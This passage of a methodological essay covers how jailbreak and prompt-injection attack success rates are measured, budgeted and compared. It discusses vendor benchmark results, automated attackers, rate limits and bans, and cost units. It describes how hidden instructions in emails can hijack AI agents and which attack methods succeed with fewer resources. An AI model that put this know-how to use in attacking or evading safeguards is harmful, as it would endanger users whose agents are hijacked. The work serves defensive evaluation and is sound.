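A failure rate also depends on the attack. Kaur therefore replaces p_u and p_s with q_1, the chance that a given test procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and q_0, the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. For n independent runs without a success, the likelihood ratio becomes

[(1 - q_1) / (1 - q_0)]^n.

If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 for any n. For example, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model also fails 10% of the time against both, so neither a success nor a failure is evidence of which kind it was used on.

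An outdated attack is also a poor test of safety. If developers have trained every recent model to refuse a well-known set of prompts, those prompts will almost always fail, whether or not a model is vulnerable to new attacks, so even thousands of failed attempts are little evidence that it can resist them.

If an expert team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 failed prompts to do the same when the per-prompt success rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real teams.

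To measure q_1, testers need a model they know to be unsafe, such as a version without safety training. Kaur writes that companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their test procedure succeeds against them. Measuring q_0 is harder because it requires a model already known to be safe.

All these formulas assume independent trials. Test sets often contain many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The formula for correlated judges also applies to each cluster of variants. With 25 variants per cluster and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

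The attempts within an adaptive attack are even less independent. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one campaign. If none of the messages succeeds, counting them as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence of safety. An independent repeat would start from the beginning with a different tester or seed and no information from the first campaign.

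Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The company tested 328 prompts, drew five responses to each, and counted four prompts as failures. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, 1.2% is the attack success rate within five attempts, and the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

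### Prompt injection at equal numbers of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. If the attack works, the agent follows the instruction and may, for example, forward private messages. Testers call each combination of task and harmful action a scenario, which plays the same role as a goal.

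Anthropic has published attack success rates by number of attempts for several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If all scenarios had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rate was close to this prediction at ten attempts but far below it at 100, because all 100 attempts failed in more than a third of the scenarios.

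In early 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer publishing numbers of this kind. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 vary widely by setting. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

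Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, compares different companies' models on a benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. The attacks are fixed, so they don't adapt to the model being tested.

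| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not stated | not stated | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company, and most of the others had attack success rates between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. Every model faced the same number of attempts, so these rates are much better for comparing models than one-shot rates from separate reports.

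Test conditions still differed between models. The Claude models ran with their standard classifiers but without protections specific to prompt injection, while Anthropic understands that rivals' public services may or may not have included extra safeguards. Qwen 3.8, a rival model, was not tested on the graphical interface scenarios, where most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. The comparison also leaves out models that participants had attacked directly in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse.

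Fable 5.1's rates are based on only five successes, which the card reports from 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the uncertainty in that count would put the rate at 15 attempts between roughly 0.3% and 2.4%. Even the top of that range is well below Gemini's 9.2%, so Fable 5.1's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Using the same number of attempts doesn't make results from different versions of a benchmark comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Because the test changed, the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the model became less safe.

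OpenAI also publishes prompt injection results. For GPT-5.6, attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often than those sent directly in chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). To compare these rates with Anthropic's, a reader would need to know the number of attempts behind each one, and the scenarios would have to be the same.

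### Trained attackers with 200 attempts

The September card says that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, and reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The firm trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. It trained a second version for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows results with Anthropic's prompt injection safeguards on and the models using extended reasoning.

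| Model | First attacker: successful attempts | First attacker: scenarios broken | Second attacker: successful attempts | Second attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.1% | 18 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 2.4% | 20 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 11 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.1% | 5 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 stopped 99.6% of the first attacker's attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios. A company could truthfully advertise either number. Anthropic publishes both, so readers can see that the failures were spread over many scenarios.

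Against the second attacker, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. The safeguards would therefore help a lot against an attacker who makes only a few attempts, but hardly at all against one who makes 200.

So many scenarios were broken that the total no longer separates the models. The second attacker had its lowest success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1, but it broke one fewer scenario against Sonnet 5, a difference too small to mean much. The number of scenarios broken within 10 or 20 attempts would distinguish the models better, and Gray Swan could calculate it from the existing runs.

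Shade's extra attempts explain little of the difference between its results and those on the fixed benchmark. On that benchmark's coding scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 had a 0.3% success rate after 15 attempts. At the same rate per attempt, 200 attempts would have reached about 4%, but Shade broke 95% of its scenarios when the safeguards were off. The scenarios were different, but Shade's training probably accounts for most of the gap. The count of 200 also excludes the attempts Shade made during training.

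These tests compare Claude models with each other, so they provide no evidence about rivals' models. They also measure a combination of models, because in Anthropic's system an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier detects possible cyber misuse. In the second attacker's runs without the safeguards, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The 57% is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5.1's own robustness, though it fairly measures the system customers would use without the extra safeguards.

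Fable 5.1 did much better with the graphical interface. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in total, and succeeded twice, in two different scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Fewer attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, but they affected more scenarios, so which model looks safer depends on whether we count attempts or scenarios. Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise.

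The card's browser test used 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to newer models. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios.

That limit applies to the whole system and is weaker evidence about the safeguards themselves. Without the safeguards, the attacks succeeded in only 10 of the 110 scenarios, so the safeguards probably had nothing to stop in the other 100. Zero successful attacks in those 10 scenarios is consistent with a safeguard failure rate of up to 26%. Results from the other models strengthen the case for the safeguards. Across all four Claude models, the number of broken scenarios fell from 37 to one when auto mode was on, although many of those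 37 may be the same scenarios counted for several models.

### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Anthropic describes its tests with 200 attempts as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. If a company can reliably stop attackers after five attempts, ASR@5 is more relevant to its system than ASR@200.

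Companies can limit attempts by restricting how many requests an account may send, banning accounts that appear to be attacking, and reviewing past conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI says that its protection against cyber abuse combines refusal training and classifiers with offline detection and threat disruption. Refusal training and classifiers lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, while detection and disruption can limit how many attempts an attacker makes.

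A simple model shows what a ban contributes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The chance that an attacker succeeds before being banned is

p / (p + d - pd).

How much a ban protects a system depends on how hard it is for a banned attacker to return. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and there are no bans, an attacker can expect to succeed eventually. If each failure carries a 10% risk of a ban, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. But if the attacker can open ten accounts that the company doesn't connect, the chance rises to about 62%.

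Monitoring can also change which defence is better. In the comparison on Gemma, successful attacks against SAGE took dozens of attempts on average, while those against Llama Guard took about two. A company that banned attackers after ten failures would have good reason to prefer SAGE, but without bans, the two defences were about equal at 100 attempts.

Offline detection examines conversations after they have taken place, so any delay in review gives an attacker more attempts. If an account is allowed 100 requests an hour and review takes a day to catch it, the attacker has up to 2,400 attempts. A rate limit and fast review together can justify a small k when neither could alone.

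To justify testing with a small number of attempts (k), a company should measure its limits on users' attempts as well as its model, rather than only state that it has monitoring. Testers could attack the live system from ordinary accounts and record how many attempts they make before each ban, how quickly they return, and how often the company bans harmless users.

Even strict limits apply only to attempts on the protected system. Attackers can search for prompts on another model and use their few allowed attempts on the best candidates. For example, some of the browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still worked on Fable 5.1 without the safeguards.

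Prompt injection can also bypass limits on individual accounts. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email, containing a hidden instruction, to a thousand inboxes. Each recipient's agent reads it once, on behalf of a legitimate customer, so no single account shows repeated attacks. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of following the instruction, the attacker has a 63% chance of compromising at least one.

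The outcomes may not be independent, since the agents run on the same model and read the same text. In the extreme case, an email works on either all of them or none. A 0.1% success rate then means that one email in a thousand compromises every recipient, although the expected number of victims is still one per email, as it would be if the outcomes were independent. To detect such an attack, a company would have to look for the same suspicious content across many customers' accounts, because a limit on each account would never take effect.

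## Proposals for reporting and matching budgets

Most of the mismatches described so far would be easy to spot if papers stated what each ASR counts. Several groups have proposed rules for reporting this. They disagree most about which resource to hold equal when comparing attacks, and that choice can change which attack ranks higher.

### Defining the rate and keeping the records

Chouldechova and colleagues use the framework described earlier to recommend that testers define the quantity each rate is meant to estimate and check that answering each request would be harmful. They also recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack, and correct the rates where the judge's errors differ between them.

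None of this advice specifies how many attempts to allow or which resources to equalise, so two teams could both follow it and still publish rates that readers can't compare. Measuring the judge's accuracy this way also takes many human labels. Ten attacks on five models make 50 pairings, so 100 labels for each would require 5,000.

Readers can rarely repair a comparison without detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues often found that ASR definitions were ambiguous and the code for calculating the rates was missing, and they ran new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail they needed. Nguyen and colleagues list what a log should contain: every prompt and response in order, the search each belonged to, the scores used to stop the attack or choose an answer, and any failed calls. They don't claim that all these records exist for their own study.

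As with FITD and CoA, a lenient judge can stop an attack before it has used its full budget. A stricter judge's success rate on the same run is then only a lower bound on the rate the full budget would give. Testers can avoid this by running the attack to its full budget on a random sample of goals, even after the judge marks a success.

### A common limit for conversational attacks

Zhang and colleagues propose fixed limits on the turns in a conversation, the retries per turn, the total interactions and the number of strategies an attack may sample. Each limit prevents a different way of getting extra tries. For example, an attack limited only in turns can restart any number of times, and one limited only in restarts can keep retrying the same turn.

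A small shared budget penalises methods built for a long search. For example, ActorBreaker did much worse under Zhang and colleagues' smaller budget, but this doesn't show that it is a poor choice for an attacker with a larger budget.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that turns published attacks into runnable code, runs each attack with the settings from its original paper, on the grounds that a single query or token budget for all attacks could change how a method is meant to work. It then plots each attack's success rate against its average token use. Using the original settings keeps the methods intact but gives only one point per attack. If one attack reaches 90% and another reaches 80% with far fewer tokens, the plot doesn't show how often the first would have succeeded with that smaller number of tokens.

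A better compromise is to cap only the total number of target responses and let each attack divide them between turns, retries and restarts. Each attack's developers could tune that division on a separate set of goals. X-Teaming might use 50 responses on ten short conversations, while Crescendo might use them to repair a few conversations. Running the test at both a small and a large total would show whether the longer search improves the results. The four separate limits are still useful for finding out which part of an attack makes it work, which was Zhang and colleagues' main aim.

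### Curves and baselines

Nguyen et al. recommend reporting success across a range of budgets where the records allow it, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single limit. This requires testers to agree on what counts toward the budget. He et al. count every reply the target generates independently, including refusals, blocked replies, batched replies and replies collected during an attack's warm-up. At temperature zero, an attack with eight fixed templates has no new prompts after eight queries, so they report its success rate after those eight instead of padding the test with duplicates.

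Nguyen and colleagues also want every attack compared with the unmodified request under the same response budget. If an attack gets five responses per goal, the tester would send the plain request five times as well as once. This baseline is much more informative when results are reported for each goal. Without them, if an attack succeeds on 60% of goals and plain repetition on 40%, the attack could have added anything from 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on how many goals succeed under both. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest random changes to the prompt as a harder baseline.

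Full curves take more work to produce, but often not much more, since testers can calculate the rates at smaller budgets from stored responses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that attack or defend computer systems, calculates which completed runs would have succeeded under a lower spending limit. Each comparison therefore involves the same model, task and run. Curves can also reveal wasted spending. In one of the study's defensive tests, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement.

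Cutting a 50-response run off after ten responses probably underestimates what an attack tuned for a ten-response limit could do, because the tuned attack might make its main request sooner. Testers can check this with one additional run under the real limit.

### Spread across configurations

Most attacks have settings that their users must choose, and papers tend to report the choice that worked best. Maple and colleagues ask for the success rate of every configuration tested, the best and the mean, the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeded, and a measure of spread:

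(best ASR - mean ASR) / best ASR.

The measure is 0 when all configurations do equally well and close to 1 when only one works. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best of nine configurations reached 69% and the mean was about 40%, so the measure is 0.43. Maple and colleagues also tested 36 configurations of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a letter code and sends the request in that code. The measure was between 0.80 and 0.86 on three models.

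Those high values depend heavily on which configurations the testers included, so a researcher could make an attack look erratic by adding configurations that nobody would use. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best configuration reached 52%, but 24 of the 36 never succeeded. Without those 24, the measure falls from 0.86 to 0.59. With only the six configurations from the most successful row of the grid, it falls to 0.24, yet those six together succeeded on 83% of goals, compared with 85% for all 36.

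By the paper's definition, those six settings leave all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not in code. The best configuration on each of the three models came from this row. Bijection learning's best scores may therefore reflect the example exchanges in the prompt, or the models' readiness to answer, rather than the code. A resampling baseline would help separate these explanations.

The share of goals reached by at least one configuration allows up to 36 tries per goal. Maple and colleagues would need to compare it with the share reached when the best single configuration is run the same number of times, as with X-Teaming's plans.

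One answer to the objection about cost is that authors have usually run several configurations already and only need to report them. That is reasonable for small open-weight models. However, Maple and colleagues left out closed frontier models because testing every configuration through a paid service would have been too expensive. For those models, testers could choose a few configurations in advance and publish all the results.

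Consistency scores can also mislead when reported without success rates. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research for a leading IEEE security conference, measures an attack's stability by the standard deviation of its results. A score of zero counts as perfectly stable, but an attack that always fails also scores zero.

### Which cost to hold equal

He and colleagues compare attacks using the same number of responses from the target model, partly because companies limit queries. They also argue that every attack on a closed model has to query it, while helper models and gradient calculations are optional, and that anyone can count responses, even from a model whose size is secret.

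Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that counting queries ignores differences in how much computation attacks use. They count floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic, across the target, the judge, any model that writes prompts and any gradient calculations. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens. The approach follows the concept of a work factor in computer security, the computation needed to break a system. Operation counts don't depend on the hardware, and testers can convert them into energy or money for a particular machine.

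Counting queries and counting computation gave different rankings of two attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. With ten queries, PAIR succeeded on 98% of goals and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise a request, succeeded on 86%. But JailBroken succeeded on half the goals after an average of 21 trillion operations, compared with 31 trillion for PAIR, which also has to run a second model.

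The difference in units may not explain the whole reversal, because one comparison is at ten queries and the other is at a 50% success rate, which JailBroken may also have reached in fewer queries. The absolute figures are doubtful too. By the paper's formula and its average input lengths, a single verdict from the judge should take at least 29 trillion operations, which is more than JailBroken's entire total. Either that total was interpolated below the first query or the totals leave out some of the judge's computation.

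Both units miss something an attacker would care about. Ehghaghi et al. developed GCG suffixes on a model with half a billion parameters and sent them to Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of goals. Counting target responses leaves out the search on the smaller model. Counting operations includes that search but gives little indication of how many suspicious queries the target's provider would see. He et al. add that outsiders can't calculate the operations used by a closed model.

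Xu and colleagues measured tokens and time. The table combines their average costs with their success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | ASR | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | 58% | 889 | 15 |
| ReNeLLM | 66% | 5,682 | 48 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40% | 57,205 | 428 |
| PAIR | 37% | 74,162 | 112 |
| ActorBreaker | 68% | 81,789 | 336 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 97% | 444,005 | 668 |

LLM-Adaptive, which optimises its prompts using the target's output probabilities, had the highest success rate but used 500 times as many tokens as CodeAttacker, a set of programming templates. Attacks can also rank differently by tokens than by time. AutoDAN-Turbo used fewer tokens than PAIR but took almost four times as long. The token totals combine the target with any helper models, so a token from a small helper counts as much as one from a large target. Xu and colleagues define attack success rate as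 successes divided by attempts, so these rates may not be the share of goals achieved.

Stating budgets in dollars lets readers compare the cost of an attack with what the answer is worth to the attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker can expect to spend before finding a reusable jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a field such as chemistry. The estimate rises with the price of each attempt and falls when working jailbreaks are common among the candidates. It also depends on how the attacker tests candidates, so the study gives separate figures for an attacker who screens them with a cheaper test first and one who runs the full test on each. Dollar figures go out of date quickly. If a provider halved its prices, its model would become half as expensive to attack by this measure, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

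Human work is the easiest part of an attack's budget to leave out. He and colleagues acknowledge that their count omits the work of writing templates, along with tokens and prices. In their main test, eight handwritten programming templates succeeded on an average of 91% of goals, a higher rate than every automated attack except ReNeLLM reached with 100 responses. An attacker without those templates would have to write them first, so a budget of eight responses understates the work involved. Li and colleagues recorded how many minutes each human tester needed, which shows that research teams can measure this work.

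### One comparison in three units

The choice of unit can determine which attack appears stronger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single-message attack succeeds on 10% of attempts and a five-turn conversation on 35%. Assume also that all goals are equally difficult, attempts are independent, and the judge scores only the last reply in a conversation.

The single-message attack uses a 1,600-token prompt and gets a 400-token reply, for a total of 2,000 tokens. Each turn of the conversation has a 100-token message and a 200-token reply. The model processes the earlier turns again each time, so the conversation takes 3,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, for a total of 4,500.

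| Equal budget per goal (invented figures) | Single message | Five-turn conversation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 10 attempts, 65% | 10 attempts, 99% | Conversation |
| 10 target responses | 10 attempts, 65% | 2 attempts, 58% | Single message |
| 18,000 target tokens | 9 attempts, 61% | 4 attempts, 82% | Conversation |

Each single message has a 10% chance of success, so about 4.1 of them are needed to match the roughly 35% chance of one conversation (1 - 0.9^4.1 ≈ 0.35). The conversation is therefore more efficient in any unit in which it uses less than 4.1 times as much as a single message. That is true of attempts, where the two are equal, and of tokens, where the conversation uses 2.25 times as many, but not of target responses, where it uses five times as many.

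Even when budgets are measured only in tokens, the result can depend on how the tester counts them. If a helper model uses another 4,500 tokens to write each conversation, and the tester counts those equally, a conversation uses 4.5 times as many tokens as a single message. The single message then does better, by 61% to 58%. If the tester counts each piece of text in the conversation only once, the conversation uses 1,500 tokens, fewer than the single message.

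Real goals differ in difficulty, so there would be no fixed threshold of 4.1. The winning attack could then also change with the size of the budget, so a comparison in any of these units would need a curve across budget sizes.

### Combining success and cost

Some researchers combine success and cost in one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each failed goal a score of zero and each successful one a score of

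1 - c × (K/N)^2,

where K is the number of steps the attack used, N is the maximum and c is a constant that the study sets at 0.2. A success therefore scores at least 0.8, even if it uses the whole budget.

The choice of the constant c can change which attack ranks higher. Suppose attack A succeeds on 80% of goals almost immediately, while attack B succeeds on 95% but always needs the full budget. With c = 0.2, A scores about 0.80 and B scores 0.76. With c = 0.1, A stays at about 0.80 and B rises to 0.86. Experiments can't determine the correct value of c, because it expresses how much an attacker minds making more queries.

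*TRACE* (2026), a study of conversational attacks, divides the average cost per goal by the ASR to get the cost per success. It measures a defence by how many times the defence multiplies this cost. Dividing Xu and colleagues' token counts by their success rates gives about 1,500 tokens per success for CodeAttacker and 458,000 for LLM-Adaptive. By this measure, CodeAttacker is about 300 times as efficient, but LLM-Adaptive succeeded far more often. Someone who needs one particular answer gains nothing from successes on other requests, so cost per success better suits an attacker who doesn't mind which goals succeed, such as someone producing spam.

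Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success, harm, resources and sensitivity to settings separately rather than as a single score. That seems right for published comparisons, because readers can always combine separate figures but often can't recover them from a combined score.

### Choosing a budget for a particular attacker

Testing two attacks with the same budget, such as 100 responses each, shows which one uses it better, but a real attacker might use a different number of responses for each. To support a claim about risk, the tester needs to base the budgets on what limits the attacker.

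| Attacker | Main limit | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider using a monitored service | Queries before a ban | ASR by target responses |
| Someone running an open-weight model | Computing power and time | ASR by operations, or by hours on a named chip |
| Someone copying a published prompt | Access to a prompt that works | One-shot ASR of that prompt, with the cost of finding it stated separately |
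| Sender of hidden instructions to many AI agents | Number of agents that read them | Success rate per reading, and how far the outcomes are linked |
| Team of paid experts | Working hours | ASR by hours of work |

Many attackers face more than one limit, so testers should usually report more than one unit. He et al. count both calls to the helper model that writes prompts and responses from the target. They treat one attack as more efficient than another only if it needs no more of either resource and less of at least one. None of the attacks that use a helper model was the most efficient at every success level they checked. When the ranking depends on the unit, the claim should name the unit, as in "stronger for an attacker with fewer than 20 queries".

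Chouldechova and colleagues don't require a rate for red teaming that only aims to find examples of failure, since one confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. The number of attempts is still worth reporting, because a developer should worry more about a failure on the first try than about one after 10,000. The exemption doesn't cover claims that one attack is stronger than another or that a model is less safe than other models, nor does it cover tests that find no failures. As Kaur argues, the value of finding no failures depends on the number of trials and on how often the same procedure succeeds against an unsafe model.

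### A model report

The following table reports the two invented attacks from the worked example. Both used the same 200 goals and the same version of the model, at temperature 1. On each goal, an attack stopped at its first success or after 20 responses from the model, and a person confirmed every success.

| Item (invented figures) | Single message | Five-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 message, 1 reply | 5 turns, last reply scored |
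| After a failure | New message | New conversation, no retries |
| ASR at 5, 10 and 20 target responses | 41%, 65%, 88% | 35%, 58%, 82% |
| Unmodified request with the same responses | 5%, 10%, 18% | 5%, 10%, 18% |
| Tokens per attempt (target + helper) | 2,000 + 0 | 4,500 + 4,500 |
| Work before the test | 30 hours of writing | 4,000 target responses |
| Configurations tried, and their mean ASR at 10 responses | 3, 48% | 1, 58% |
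| Judge's false positive rate on this attack's replies | 0.5% | 2% |

The single-message team chose its best template on a separate set of goals, so the choice did not inflate the 65%. With 200 goals, the gap of seven points at ten responses is about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The report should also include the result for each goal. If the attacks tend to succeed on the same goals, comparing them goal by goal would measure the gap more precisely with the same data.
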